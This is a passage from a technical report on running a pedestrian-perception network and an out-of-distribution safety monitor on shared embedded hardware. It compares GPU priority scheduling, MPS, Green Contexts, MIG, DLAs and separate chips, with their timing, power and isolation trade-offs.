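A scheduler can let urgent work interrupt other work. Han, Zhou and Li (2024) point out in *Pantheon* that mobile and embedded GPUs mostly offer only two priority levels, one for real-time tasks and one for everything else. Two levels help when a monitor competes with a voice assistant, but much less when it competes with the perception stack, because both are real-time tasks.

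Research schedulers offer finer control. *Enabling Transparent Priority Scheduling for NVIDIA GPUs* (Weaver and Bakita, 2025) orders waiting programs by priority without changing the programs. When MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, competed for the GPU, its longest delay was 32–41% shorter than under NVIDIA's own scheduler. *DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) combines priorities with running several networks on the GPU at once. *Deadline-Based Scheduling for GPU with Preemption Support* (Capodieci, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2019) orders work by deadline instead.

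Giving one task priority delays the other. If the monitor runs first, perception in the example finishes 12 ms later on every frame, and at 100 km/h the car travels another 0.33 m before it can react to an ordinary pedestrian. If perception runs first, the monitor's finish time varies with how long perception takes. When a crowded scene takes perception 25 ms instead of 20, the monitor finishes after 37 ms, which is past the end of the frame period.

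Running perception first seems the better default when both fit within the period, since ordinary hazards are far more common than novel ones. If perception can fill the whole period, as YOLO did on the Nano, the monitor should run first, because otherwise it may never run in the scenes where perception is slowest.

### Dividing the GPU

Partitioning gives each program its own part of the GPU. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three NVIDIA methods. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use the GPU at once but doesn't fully separate them. Green Contexts use software to reserve a set of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) for each program, and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware.

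They first measured how much speed a network loses on half of a Jetson Orin Nano's GPU. These are the highest rates, in images per second, at which each network met every deadline:

| Network | Whole GPU | Half the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet-18 | 127 | 70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58 | 36 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 33 | 18 |

Halving the GPU made each of the six tested networks 1.6 to 1.8 times slower. At these speeds, two halves running together would process 9–24% more images than the whole GPU working on one image at a time. That gain is modest, and the main reason to partition the GPU is predictable timing.

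Partitioning the Orin Nano's GPU gave networks their own streaming multiprocessors (SMs), but they still missed deadlines because the GPU slowed down. With both halves busy, the board approached its 20-watt limit and the GPU's clock speed dropped to about half. When Martín and colleagues moved the test to a Jetson AGX Orin, with the same number of SMs per program and more power available, the missed deadlines almost disappeared.

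Power could become a problem on the AGX Orin too. PixOOD, the non-generative detector that de Martino and colleagues accelerated, drew 33 watts when it ran continuously at 75 frames per second. That is more than half of the module's 60-watt maximum, before counting perception. At 25 frames per second it needs about a third as much power, so limiting a monitor's frame rate also helps keep the clock speed stable.

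Programs running under Green Contexts still share memory bandwidth. When Martín and colleagues ran four programs on the AGX Orin, ResNet-18 showed no interference under any method, while ConvNeXt-Large clearly benefited from both MPS and Green Contexts. These results don't quite fit their conclusion that small networks such as ResNet-18 are more sensitive to contention because they spend more of their time waiting for memory. Given these results, a small VAE may be easy to run beside other small networks, but the test gives less evidence about running it beside a perception stack that uses most of the bandwidth.

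MPS has more serious drawbacks for this purpose. It has been available on NVIDIA's embedded GPUs since CUDA 12.5, but Bakita and Anderson found that two programs each allowed half the GPU can end up on the same half, leaving the other half idle. When the competing program used memory heavily, MPS gave only slightly better times than no partitioning. If one program crashes, it can also bring down every other program using MPS, so a crash in perception could stop the monitor meant to catch perception errors.

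In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means that no failure can spread from one part of a system to another and violate a safety requirement. If software with different safety levels shares a processor, the developers have to demonstrate this freedom or develop all of that software to the highest of those levels. Interference can include late results as well as crashes or corrupted memory. Freedom from interference would be hard to demonstrate for MPS. *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) still describes predictable timing for neural networks as a major challenge.

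Bakita and Anderson's tool, nvtaskset, assigns each program to specific parts of the GPU and can change these assignments while the programs run. In their tests on an A100 data-centre GPU, it isolated programs much better than MPS and sometimes better than MIG. But because it builds on MPS, a crash in one program can still stop the others.

MIG gives the strongest separation of NVIDIA's three methods, but for years it was available only on data-centre GPUs. It also wastes some capacity. Bakita and Anderson found that turning it on made 9% of the A100's cores unusable.

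NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge* announces MIG for the Jetson Thor, and NVIDIA's setup guide, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, describes MIG as providing hardware-level isolation. In the forum post *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user who tried it reports that the GPU's 20 SMs divide only into fixed slices of 8 and 12, and that both slices share memory. Programs in separate slices could therefore still compete for memory bandwidth.

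The Thor's fixed slices might suit the single-camera example. If perception takes 20 ms and the monitor 12 ms on the whole GPU, and both slow down in the same proportion as the networks on the Orin Nano, perception would take about 28 to 31 ms on 12 SMs and the monitor 23 to 27 ms on 8. Both would finish within a 33 ms frame period, and a slow frame in perception would no longer delay the monitor's start. Perception would respond 8 to 11 ms later than with the whole GPU to itself. These times are only an extrapolation from the Orin Nano, and memory traffic could use up the small margin.

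### A second accelerator or a separate chip

Some chips, such as the Orin, have a deep learning accelerator (DLA) beside the GPU. Running the monitor on the DLA leaves the GPU for perception. In *Multi-model inference paralle on jetson agx orin*, another forum post, a developer describes trying the DLA after finding that two networks on the GPU ran one after the other. The DLA didn't support all of the network's layers, and inference became very slow.

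A plain convolutional encoder is probably a better candidate for the DLA than a diffusion detector, because the encoder uses only a few common operations. The engineer should check every layer before training, as with the Edge TPU. The DLA and the GPU share main memory, so the monitor can still run slower when perception is moving a lot of data.

Programmable chips (FPGAs) can hold several accelerators, one for each network. *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, by Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues, describes the timing of such platforms as highly predictable, but Que and colleagues still saw late frames on the AMD Kria KR260.

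A monitor on a separate chip is the most protected from perception's load, but it needs more hardware, power and cooling. It also has to receive the images. A 1920×1080 colour frame is 6.2 MB, which takes at least 10 ms to send over a 5 Gbit/s USB link. A 224×224 copy takes about 0.24 ms, but the main computer has to shrink each frame before sending it, so the monitor can still be delayed when that computer's CPU is busy.

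A direct connection from the camera to the monitor's chip avoids that delay. It also keeps the monitor working if the main computer crashes, provided the chip has its own power supply and its own way to request a stop.
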